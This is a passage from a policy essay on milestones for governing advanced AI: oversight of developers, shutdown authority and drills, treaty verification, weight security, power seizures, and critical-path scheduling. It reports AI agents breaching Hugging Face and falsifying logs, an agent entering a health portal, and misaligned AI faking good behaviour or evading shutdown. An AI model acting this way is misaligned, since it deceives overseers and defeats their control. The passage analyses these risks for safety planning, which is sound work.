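added up over every version of the problem we might face. Suppose the problem has a 50 per cent chance of being easy, 30 of being middling and 20 of being very hard, and that today's institutions would cope 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time respectively. (These figures are invented.) The overall chance of success is 62 per cent. Improving the middling case by 20 points adds 6 points to the total, while the same improvement in the very hard case adds 4 and probably costs much more.

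How hard the problem is affects how strict the tests for each milestone should be. Carlsmith's extreme case is a world where a new algorithm lets anybody turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence. To be safe even in that world, a government would have to police every phone on Earth. Carlsmith still finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and he objects to approaches under which we die if it is.

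### Waystations

Carlsmith uses "waystation" to mean an intermediate state that planners can aim for. His examples include a global pause, AI systems that do alignment research, a big advance in understanding what happens inside AI models, and a coalition of countries that take safety seriously. As he understands it, MIRI's leaders want a global pause first and then people with enhanced abilities, perhaps digital emulations of human brains, because these would start with human motives. Someone else could skip the emulations and rely on AI systems to do the research. Waystations are therefore optional, whereas a path that skips a milestone can succeed only by luck.

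People who reach a waystation still need a route onward, and Carlsmith thinks a good waystation makes it clear why the rest of the route becomes much easier. By that standard, some milestones are also good waystations. Better security against theft and an income that doesn't depend on a job are both worth having even without a treaty. The power to stop AI development is more doubtful by itself, because a president who held it without limits could use it against the competitors of friendly companies.

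### Seeing what developers are doing

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. Officials who inspected only products on sale would have had no reason to examine that model.

A government has passed this milestone if its officials can name the most capable system each developer is running, whether or not it is public, and say roughly how much compute is going into its successor and what has gone wrong recently. An auditor could check whether officials know what has gone wrong by taking the ten most serious incidents in a company's own records and counting how many the government knew about within three days. If it knew about only two, officials are mostly seeing what the company wants them to see.

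Government access to new models before release can give false comfort, because it may begin after a company has already used a model internally for months. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that asks for a month of access before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. If a company used a new model internally for six months before releasing it, officials would first see it after five months, when it might already have done much of the work on the next model.

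In September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) The companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. But the accord is voluntary and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, creates no common auditor or single method of testing. Two companies could therefore both receive clean reports that mean quite different things.

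The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The European Union already has legal powers of this kind. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models and, in serious cases, require companies to withdraw them from the European market. These powers are much more useful for models sold in Europe than for a model that an American company keeps for its own research.

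In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that her new version would add audits and disclosure for AI that helps build new AI with little human involvement. If it passes, the new version would cover much of what officials can't see now. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

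### Stopping dangerous development

Shutting down a model takes both legal authority and practical means, and a government can have only one of them. A court order has no effect if nobody knows where the copies of the model are running, and an engineer who could switch off a data centre in a minute may have no right to do it. This milestone requires a named official who can lawfully order the shutdown, a company that can carry it out, and some way for outsiders to confirm it.

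The obvious test is to order a shutdown and time how long the company takes to comply. People could easily mistake a power that exists only in a statute, or a switch that cuts off customers but leaves the company's own agents running, for success.

The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill closest to this milestone, was still in committee in late November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting other officials.

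Ted Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might well not have covered that breach. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, this revenue requirement leaves out new models, which have earned nothing yet and which people understand least.

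The penalties are also modest for companies this large. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it could ignore the order, pay the fine and keep 85 per cent of its revenue. Fifteen days is also slow if the worry is an AI that improves from week to week. Both faults would be easy to correct, and even the present version would make companies build the means to shut their systems down.

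Lieu becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, and his party will have majorities in both chambers. Lau and colleagues put those majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. If everyone voted, overriding a presidential veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, including 31 representatives and 11 senators from outside the Democratic party. Trump may not veto a bill, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that he has objected to most things that might slow the industry.

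### Verifying a rival's restraint

Only routes that include an agreement between rivals need this milestone, but without it such an agreement is meaningless. Plan A's inspection scheme is one way to reach the milestone.

A good test would be a joint trial in which engineers from one country hide forbidden training runs in a few cooperating data centres and inspectors from the other country look for them. If inspectors find ten hidden runs out of ten, they can be 95 per cent confident only that their true detection rate is above 74 per cent (0.05^(1/10)). To show with the same confidence that it is above 95 per cent, they would have to find 59 out of 59. The trials also wouldn't test whether inspectors can find data centres that nobody has declared. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute in the year before a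 deal, even if the United States carried out Plan A competently, so inspectors need a separate search for missing chips.

Talks between governments are not verification, though the two are easy to confuse. China's commerce ministry said in September that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side, are nearly identical, except that the American one calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese one the "AI" dialogue.

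In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This could be useful because if American and Chinese engineers measure dangerous capabilities in the same way, diplomats can later write a limit that means the same thing in both countries.

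The incident channel carries only what each side chooses to report, and even that takes preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need domestic systems that require big AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other, and probably hire technical staff. The channel therefore depends partly on the first milestone, because American officials can't warn Beijing about an escaped agent if OpenAI hasn't told Washington about it.

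Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship can bear. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which gives it less reason to accept limits. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two presidents were friendly when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but still disagreed about AI chips and export controls.

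America's export controls also show how hard it is to keep track of chips. Commerce Department agents suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, of smuggling and investigated it for months before the department restricted trade with it in late November 2026. The same month, the department moved to close a loophole, also described by Lau and colleagues, that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Officials counting chips under a treaty would have more help, since both governments would be ordering companies to cooperate, but their record so far is poor.

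### Securing models and dangerous capabilities

Security matters on every route, but for different reasons. Under Plan C, a company that pauses for safety loses its whole lead if somebody steals the model during the pause. Under Plan A, companies publish their methods but not the weights, so a theft would give a covert project the weights, which are the only thing the rules keep from it.

A company can test whether a model is safe from theft by hiring professional attackers, giving them several months and an ordinary employee's pass, and seeing whether they get the weights out. It can test for misuse by asking specialists in biology or hacking to get dangerous help from the model despite its safeguards. Both tests need repeating because the attackers will also have better AI next year.

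The absence of any known theft is weak evidence that none has happened, since a skilled thief may leave no trace. Nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face breach, and they tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. Security teams usually reconstruct a break-in from logs. If an AI system can edit them, the company needs a second record that the system can't reach, and an auditor who sees only the first can't verify what happened.

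Australia later said that, in another incident, an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. The accord's signatories promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That is the right aim, but they don't yet know how to guarantee it.

Companies have also protected dangerous capabilities by restricting who can use them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, then added 150 more organisations in June. There are good reasons to let defenders use such a model early. But if each of the 150 had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance (an invented figure) of letting a criminal in during the year, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 14 per cent. A company that expands access has to improve its partners' security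 as well as its own.

### Evidence for trusting AI with more power

How much evidence people need depends on what they hand over. A company that lets an AI sort its invoices can correct a mistake the next day, but nobody could correct a mistake in Plan A's handoff. The milestone is therefore a series of thresholds, each with its own safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under a permanent halt, people avoid the highest thresholds because they never build superintelligence. Carlsmith would call this a "costly non-failure", because people keep control but give up some of the main benefits.

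A safety case can look convincing and still be wrong, so someone has to test the methods behind it. An outside team could train a hidden fault into a copy of a model, such as a tendency to sabotage safety research when nobody seems to be watching, and give the copy to the developer without saying what the fault is. If the developer's methods can't find a planted fault, those methods shouldn't reassure anyone about faults that arose by accident. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a planted fault may be easier to find than an accidental one.

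A long record of good behaviour can mislead because, as Kokotajlo says, a misaligned AI might behave well until it no longer has to. Having a human in the loop can also give false assurance. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The rule is sensible while the evidence is so poor, but an officer who has to review 200 AI recommendations in an hour has 18 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them.

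This seems to be the milestone furthest from completion, and in one respect it is getting harder to reach. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits of frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, and that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". Advocates of regulation also complain that companies reveal less about their models' internal reasoning while the models do more work on their own. If they are right, auditors would learn less each year unless their tools improved.

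An automated alignment researcher, the waystation Carlsmith finds most interesting, might reverse this. People would need only enough evidence to trust the AI to do research in a closed environment, with other systems checking its work. They could then use the results to decide whether to give AI more power. The risk is that they come to depend on the automated researcher's own account of whether AI is safe.

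### Preventing a seizure of power

In the past, people who wanted to seize power had to persuade many others to help, and some refused. A chief executive who controls the best AI may no longer need the cooperation of thousands of employees, and a president with AI soldiers may no longer need the army's consent. Passing this milestone means keeping a check on seizures of power that serves the same purpose as those refusals.

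One could test this milestone with a staged illegal order. With permission from a court or a legislature, testers pose as the chief executive and tell the company's engineers and AI agents to do something plainly forbidden, such as switching off the logs or building a secret loyalty into the next model. The company passes if the engineers and agents refuse and someone outside the company learns of the order. A similar exercise could use an order from a president's office, though a president seems less likely to allow it.

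The accord relies on an independent board as its last layer of protection, but such a board may offer less protection than it seems to. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, one of the signatories, resigned on 12 November. The board said on 17 November that it didn't intend to bring him back, but by 23 November it had reinstated him after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors, according to Lau and colleagues. Nobody in this case was using AI to seize control. But if a president can change a board's mind about its own chief executive within a week, it would be unwise to count on a board to resist a president who wanted something worse.

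This milestone can also conflict with the second one, since a president could misuse the power to shut AI down. Lieu's bill makes the department consult other officials first, but they all work for the same president. Requiring a judge to confirm the order within a few days would be a better safeguard and would hardly slow the response to an emergency. Protection for whistleblowers would also help, and an earlier bipartisan bill that Lieu wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte includes support for them.

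### Keeping income and influence

Governments listen to people partly because they need people's work and taxes. If AI does the work and AI companies pay the taxes, people can still vote, but governments lose much of their reason to listen to them. A credible path therefore has to protect people's income and their political influence together, since anyone who can cancel a person's income has power over that person.

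One rough measure is the share of its income that an ordinary household would keep if nobody in it had a job. A family that receives $80,000 a year, including $72,000 in wages, would keep 10 per cent. A country passes when the remaining income is enough to live on before most jobs disappear, and when no single official or company can cut it off.

Average income is a misleading sign. If nine households have $20,000 each and the tenth has $2 million, the average is $218,000. A generous payment can also mislead. Plan A's citizen's dividend would make everybody rich, but a government that could suspend it for disloyal regions would have more control over its citizens than most governments have now.

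None of the accord's four layers covers jobs or income. The public was better placed politically in late 2026. More than half of voters in the November elections said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, and incoming committee leaders were soon arguing over who would handle the subject. This is about the best time to write income protections into law, because most voters still have jobs and companies still need their labour.

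A lasting halt would ease the pressure by giving people time to adjust to existing models. Some pressure would remain, because companies could keep finding new uses for those models.

### Paper compliance

People are tempted to treat a published list like this as a box-ticking exercise. A company could satisfy most of the accord within a few months by appointing a team, hiring an auditor and forming a committee, without learning anything more about its models. Officials are similarly tempted to create new agencies, because these are easier to announce than new abilities. A checklist might even do harm if it leads a president to believe that the next step is safe.

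This is a good objection to milestones that require only that something exists. It has less force against tests of what people can do, such as a rehearsed shutdown. An official with real authority would order a company to stop one of its frontier models at an unannounced hour within an agreed month. The company would have to stop its own agents and training runs as well as its service to customers. Independent engineers would watch the data centres' power use, since a chip working hard draws far more power than an idle one. Afterwards they would look for copies the company forgot, perhaps on a partner's servers or a researcher's test machine.

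The first drill would probably go badly, but it would be worth holding because it would reveal problems. The official's order might reach a lawyer who is on holiday, or a hospital might rely on the model and have no substitute. An hour of lost sales would cost the company with annual revenue of $50 billion about $6 million, which governments could afford to cover. They could start with one data centre and leave out customers whose safety depends on the service.

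Companies can still prepare for the drill instead of the emergency. They might keep a careful list of copies only for the model that inspectors usually choose. Inspectors can make this harder by choosing a different model each time and by planting a harmless agent on an outside server, with the server owner's consent, to see whether anyone finds it. Even then, the drill involves a company that wants to comply and an AI that isn't trying to stop it. The agents that falsified their logs in July suggest that a real shutdown could be harder.

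Some legislation is also necessary. Without a law, a company can refuse to take part in the drill, or withdraw once it has something to hide. Carlsmith's later essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives capability restraint a full treatment because his earlier essays had concentrated on safety research. He wrote it as an Anthropic employee speaking for himself. A law that gives somebody the power to restrain developers is only part of the capacity to restrain AI development.

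People can't rehearse a permanent handover of power to an AI the way they can rehearse a shutdown, because a trial they can reverse isn't permanent and the AI may know that. The best they can do is extend its powers in small, reversible steps and check before each one that they could still take it back.

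## Putting the milestones in order: dependencies and deadlines

A government that accepts every milestone still has to decide which to work on first, and the most alarming one isn't always the most urgent. Much of the evidence for trusting AI with permanent power can't be gathered until stronger systems exist in secure, monitored data centres. Engineers could start work on the monitoring equipment now, and any delay will hold up everything that depends on it.

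### The critical path method

In 1959, James Kelley, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand, and Morgan Walker, an engineer at the chemical company DuPont, published a way of working out such priorities. DuPont wanted to build its plants faster without paying overtime on every job, so it had to know which jobs were holding up the rest.

In their critical path method, the planner lists the tasks, estimates how long each will take, and notes which others have to finish before it can begin. The planner then works forwards from the start date. A task can start, at the earliest, when the last of the tasks it depends on has finished. Next the planner works backwards from the end date. A task must finish, at the latest, when the first of the tasks waiting for it has to begin. Then

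slack = latest start − earliest start

A task with no slack is on the critical path, so a month's delay to it delays the whole project by a month.

### A small network from Plan A

The network below reduces Plan A to four tasks and leaves out nearly everything else. The monitoring devices take two years, the slower of Alexander's estimates. Declaring chips is assumed to take one year. Work starts in 2028 so that regulated scaling can begin in 2030, as it does in the scenario. All dates are for January.

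| Task | Depends on | Years | Earliest start and finish | Latest start and finish | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop verification devices | nothing | 2 | 2028–2030 | 2028–2030 | 0 |
| Declare chips | nothing | 1 | 2028–2029 | 2029–2030 | 1 year |
| Regulated scaling | devices and declarations | 5 | 2030–2035 | 2030–2035 | 0 |
| Pause for alignment research | regulated scaling | 5 | 2035–2040 | 2035–2040 | 0 |

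The chain through the devices takes twelve years (2 + 5 + 5) and the chain through the declarations takes eleven. If officials declared all the chips in six months, they would have a complete list by July 2028 but would then wait eighteen months for the devices, and the project would still end in 2040. If the devices were finished six months early, the project would end in mid-2039. If they took only one year, the project would end a year earlier than planned, but the two chains would then be equally long, and any further gain would require shortening both.

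The network assumes both tasks can start in 2028, which is optimistic. Few owners would declare their chips to a rival government before there was an agreement, and the scenario doesn't have one until 2029. If the governments signed on 1 January that year, the declarations would have no slack left. Signing in July would push the end of the declarations to July 2030 and delay every task that follows, even if the devices were ready. A planner therefore has to redo the calculation whenever a date changes.

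The last two tasks take ten of the twelve years, and their lengths are partly political choices. Alexander's introduction in Astral Codex Ten describes the pause as lasting about ten years, twice as long as in the scenario, which would put the end of the chain in 2045. That five-year difference is far more time than officials could save by speeding up declarations.

### How long agreements last

Delay on the path through advanced AI is more serious than delay in building a chemical plant, which costs the owner money. The path might never be completed, because the agreement that makes it possible can collapse first. Alexander considers this the biggest risk of going too slowly, and points to nuclear arms control.

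New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 launchers, according to the Quincy Institute. It took effect in February 2011. Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026). The treaty formally lasted fifteen years, twelve of them before the suspension. On-site inspections, the part that matters most to Plan A, lasted nine years. They stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

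Other treaties have lasted longer. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 held until America withdrew in 2002, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles lasted from 1988 to 2019. CENJOWS, an Indian military think-tank, treats both endings and the expiry of New START as steps in one long decline (CENJOWS, 2026). The nuclear deal with Iran took effect in January 2016, and America left it in May 2018, sixteen months into a new presidency.

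Plan A needs its agreement to hold for about eleven years, from 2029 to 2040. The two missile treaties lasted comfortably longer than that, but the Iran deal did not. Averaging their lifetimes would be misleading because these are famous cases, not a random sample. They also required less than Plan A does. New START limited weapons that both countries already had in excess, while Plan A requires the leading country to hold back a technology it expects to transform its economy and army.

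An AI treaty with strict inspections would have to reverse a wider trend in arms control. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) examined eighty years of arms control and found that nearly 40 per cent of agreements had no oversight, and that verified compliance had been in decline for thirty years. Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, adds that some strategists came to see the older treaties as too constraining, and that America and Russia have ignored, suspended, violated or left a wide range of them over the past two decades.

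For planning, it makes more sense to treat the deal's decay as a yearly risk than as a date. Someone from the AI Futures Project put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040 at about 50 per cent. Spread evenly over eleven years, that is a risk of about 6 per cent a year (1 − 0.5^(1/11)). Each extra year before the handoff would then lower the deal's chance of lasting until the handoff by about three percentage points, and a deal that had to last until 2045 would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Researchers who want another year for alignment would have to expect it to improve the outcome by enough to outweigh that added risk.

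### The hidden project

The second limit comes from chips that inspectors never find. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Kokotajlo's interview, about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. Alexander reports that if China hid the remaining 1 per cent and used it to build superintelligence, the AI Futures Project expects this would take "somewhere north of a decade". Larsen told Axios that Plan A would spread development over "maybe a decade or so", so the hidden project would take roughly as long as the lawful one.

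The estimate depends on how much a shortage of compute slows research. Larsen reports the project's best guess that an intelligence explosion with a tenth of the compute would take six times as long, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8 times.

A rough calculation shows how this produces a deadline. In Plan D, racing from the start of 2029 leads to superintelligence early in 2031, about two years later. Suppose the leading company would have used 10 per cent of the world's AI compute for its research (an invented figure). A hidden project with 1 per cent would then have a tenth as much as the leader. If Larsen's factor applied to the whole two years, the hidden project would need twelve years and would finish early in 2041.

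Plan A hands over power in 2040, so on these figures it has one year of slack. That year disappears if the factor is 5.5 rather than 6. Across Larsen's range, the hidden project would finish between 2036 and 2045, and the earlier dates fall inside the pause. If the hidden project had 1.5 per cent of the world's compute, the share Alexander uses, the same calculation would give about nine years. This is somewhat more pessimistic than the project's own model, which gives the hidden project more than a decade even with that share.

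In this calculation, the date of the agreement also matters a lot, because the hidden project would need six years to do what open racing does in one. If the agreement came in January 2030, only a year's worth of work at the racing pace would remain, and the hidden project could finish it by 2036. Signing a year late would therefore bring the deadline forward by about five years, on top of the year lost to the delay.

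The project's own story of a Chinese attempt is more hopeful. In it, the hidden Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 0.25 per cent of the world's total of about 200 million. One reader who worked through the story inferred that superintelligence would arrive in about 2044. According to TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), Halstead led this modelling, and the team was still revising the scenario and its supplements in late September.

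Larsen writes that team members had different intuitions about hidden projects while they were writing, and that substantial uncertainty remains. Most of the doubt about the slowdown factor comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving today, which researchers could find out without a treaty. He also lists two shortcuts the hidden project might take. It could steal a lawful company's weights, or it could train its own model on a lawful model's answers to customers, a method called distillation. Either shortcut would let it skip years of work, and the sum above doesn't account for them.

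The deadline can also move later. Someone from the project expects inspectors to be very confident by 2040 that no hidden project exists, partly because they will be able to use reliable lie detectors on the officials and engineers who would have to know about one. But a plan with one year of slack shouldn't depend on an invention that may come late.

### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

Even if every government kept its word, small groups would eventually be able to do what now takes a huge data centre. A later Astral Codex Ten post puts the fall in the price of computing power at 30 per cent a year. At that rate, the price would drop to about 3 per cent of its starting level after ten years (0.7^10), and a training run that cost $10 billion in 2030 would cost about $280 million in 2040. If better algorithms also halved the computing power needed every two years (a rate chosen only for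 illustration), the run would cost about $9 million, which a university or a criminal gang might be able to afford.

Plan A slows this down by licensing chips and getting most of its progress from larger training runs, but Alexander doubts that anyone could stop it entirely without authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown. He thinks the deal has to achieve its purpose before "a few decades are up". This limit is looser than the other two, unless something changes suddenly. One reader who responded to the AI Futures Project expects much more efficient analogue computers to become practical between 2030 and 2035. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's introduction to the plan answered a similar worry by saying that sudden leaps that work with little compute have been rare.

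Alexander also mentions a limit on how long to wait for safer AI, which the main scenario leaves out. People still face nuclear war and engineered pandemics while they wait, and advanced AI might reduce those risks. At some point, another year of waiting would add more danger than it removed. He guesses that this point is decades away, so it probably doesn't affect the schedule to 2040.

### Why parallel tasks run late

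A critical path calculation uses one duration for each task, which makes schedules look safer than they are. Before regulated scaling can resume, Plan A also needs good enough security to stop thieves from stealing weights. That makes three tasks running side by side: devices, declarations and security. Suppose each has an 80 per cent chance of being ready on time and the three are independent. The chance that all three are ready is

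0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

so the next stage starts late almost half the time, although each team could truthfully report that it will probably meet its date. If a late task is always a year late, the average delay to each task is under two and a half months, but the average delay to the next stage is nearly six, because it has to wait for whichever task finishes last.

If the declarations had a full year of slack, a year's delay to them would do no harm, and the chance of starting on time would rise to 64 per cent. That is a good reason to finish them early, even though doing so brought no gain in the simple network.

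Real tasks are rarely independent. Suppose the government running the programme has an even chance of being competent. If it is, each task has a 95 per cent chance of being on time, and if it isn't, 65 per cent. Each task still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all three are on time rises from 51 per cent to about 57 per cent. If the tasks always succeeded or failed together, it would be 80 per cent. But failures then happen together too, so no team is ahead of schedule and able to lend engineers to one that is behind.

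When tasks compete for the same people, keeping one on schedule can instead make another late. If there are too few security engineers, for example, putting them on the devices delays the data centres. In the worst case, no two tasks are ever late together, so all three are on time only 40 per cent of the time.

Larsen says the January 2030 date is not "loadbearing". If governments were clearly not confident in their protection against theft, they could stay paused until they were. Pausing is right when a data centre is unsafe, but the hidden project would continue during the pause. One year of slack would cover one such delay, and any further delay would mean shortening a later stage.

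### Where the method breaks down

Kelley and Walker's method suits work that people have done before, such as laying a foundation, because they know roughly how long it takes. Nobody has ever aligned a superintelligence, so the five years for alignment research in the network is closer to an allotment of time than an estimate. Planners often deal with uncertain tasks by giving a low, a likely and a high figure. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that a method for aligning superintelligence doesn't exist, the task has no average duration, and no high figure is long enough to cover that case. A sensible schedule would then include dates for checking progress and a decision about what to do if there has been no progress.

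How long a task takes depends partly on people who may want it to fail. If Chinese officials wanted to slow America down, they could see from the schedule that a long argument about the design of the monitoring devices would hold up everything, while one about declarations might cause no delay. A reader makes a related point in response to the AI Futures Project's scenario, which gives a hidden project less than a 10 per cent chance of success and concludes that China wouldn't find it worthwhile. The reader argues that signing the deal and cheating would benefit China even if the hidden project failed, because the deal would still slow America. But hiding chips might wreck the deal if anyone found them, so this depends on how much China values the deal itself.

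Unlike most construction tasks, some of these tasks need upkeep after they are finished. A list of chips starts going out of date as soon as inspectors complete it, because owners sell chips and factories make more. The devices need repairs and protection against new kinds of tampering. A planner therefore has to count upkeep as a task that lasts until 2040, with its own staff and budget. Plan A also deliberately makes some steps reversible, so the planner has to decide which earlier task to return to if a later one fails.

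The last political problem is that the network can show the earliest date at which a treaty could work, but a crisis may decide when leaders are willing to sign one. Milton Friedman advised having a plan ready for a crisis, and the same applies to equipment. Suppose that a crisis is certain in the next four years and equally likely at any time, that it leaves leaders willing to act for a few months, and that the devices take two years. Only the two-year figure is real; the rest are invented. If engineers start now, they will be ready for a crisis in the last two years, so the chance of being ready is 50 per cent. If they start a year from now, it falls to 25 per cent. A government that isn't ready will have to choose between a treaty it can't check and no treaty.

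### What to start early

A task should start early if it takes longer than the warning a government is likely to get, and the case is much stronger if several routes need it. Developing verification technology meets both conditions. Plan A needs it, and so does the halt that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which offers advice for a single national project, also recommends a dedicated effort to develop it. Governments should probably pay only for prototypes for now, because devices mass-produced for today's data centres could be useless if training moves elsewhere.

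Security is just as widely useful, since it would help under Plan C as much as under a treaty. Harris and Harris (2025) warn in *America's Superintelligence Project* that builders can't simply add security at the end, and that the infrastructure has lead times of years. A data centre that opens in 2029 may already have a design and suppliers, so anyone who wants it to resist a foreign intelligence service has to make that a requirement soon.

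Some preparation can begin without a treaty in sight, including the compute reports Lifland proposed. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would base such reports on a log of all the work a company's chips do. In their example, a company that is slowing down uses 20 per cent of its compute to make AI more capable, while a company that isn't uses 66 per cent. They argue that the basic version of the scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent, which would be enough to tell the two companies apart.

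Even people who doubt that governments should slow AI down can support much of this. Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh the harm, but in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* they still recommend work on verification, government expertise and diplomacy, because their preferred way of slowing down would be impossible without preparation. They chose measures that would have little downside, or be useful anyway, if AI never automates its own research. Their aim of extending America's lead over China is harder to judge. It would give an American company more time to spend on safety, and in Plan A China signs partly because it is losing. But Chinese leaders might also see it as proof that America means to win, and decide to hide more chips.

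Other parts of Plan A can wait. Nobody has to decide in 2027 which powers to hand to AI systems in 2040, and people will know much more about those systems by then. The data centres in Canada and Mongolia should wait too, since they are useful only under the treaty.

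## How far such scenarios can be trusted

Plan A describes a treaty, an economic boom, a five-year pause and a permanent handover of power, each growing out of the events before it. The detail makes the story easier to believe, but each added detail makes it less likely to come true. For example, the United States and China signing an AI treaty in 2029 is at least as probable as their signing it and China then building data centres in Canada, because the second outcome requires the first.

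### Why detail persuades people

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow this rule. They described a 31-year-old woman called Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second answer can't be right, but 85 per cent of the students chose it.

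The psychologists asked another group to rate how likely each statement was on a nine-point scale, in case the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. That reading makes less sense when each statement is rated separately, but 82 per cent still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, though 36 per cent of them made the same mistake.

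Professional forecasters also commit the conjunction fallacy, judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The geometric mean of the answers was 0.14 per cent. They asked the other group how likely it was that there would be both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year, and the mean was 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high. Each participant saw only one version, so, as the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, nobody could have read the shorter one as "a suspension but no invasion".

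The two averages contradict each other, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. The first group may not have thought of anything that would make the superpowers break off relations. If so, their figure was too low, and the story about Poland was a useful reminder. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

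Their experiment with motives should worry scenario writers most. Students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked several possibilities about him by likelihood. When one of these was that he had "killed one of his employees", 23 per cent ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the researchers added a motive, to stop the employee talking to the police, 50 per cent did. The motives that writers must supply for scenario scrutiny help expose weak points in a plan, but they will also make the finished story feel more probable than it is.

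### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that a path has six steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance of completing the path is

0.8^6 = 0.26

or 26 per cent. Now suppose there are two independent ways to pass each step, each with an 80 per cent chance of working. A step then fails only if both ways fail, which happens 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and the chance of completing the path is

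0.96^6 = 0.78

or 78 per cent. The steps are the same in both cases, so a list of steps tells us little unless we know what people could do when one of them goes wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages often makes an outcome look far too unlikely, an error he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes his reasons. People forget that the probability of each stage should assume that all the earlier ones succeeded, and they overlook other ways of reaching a stage. They also tend to give middling probabilities, so a sceptic who lists enough stages can make almost anything look impossible. His example is the analyst Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate in 2016. Even odds at each stage would have given Trump less than a 2 per cent chance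 of the nomination, which he went on to win.

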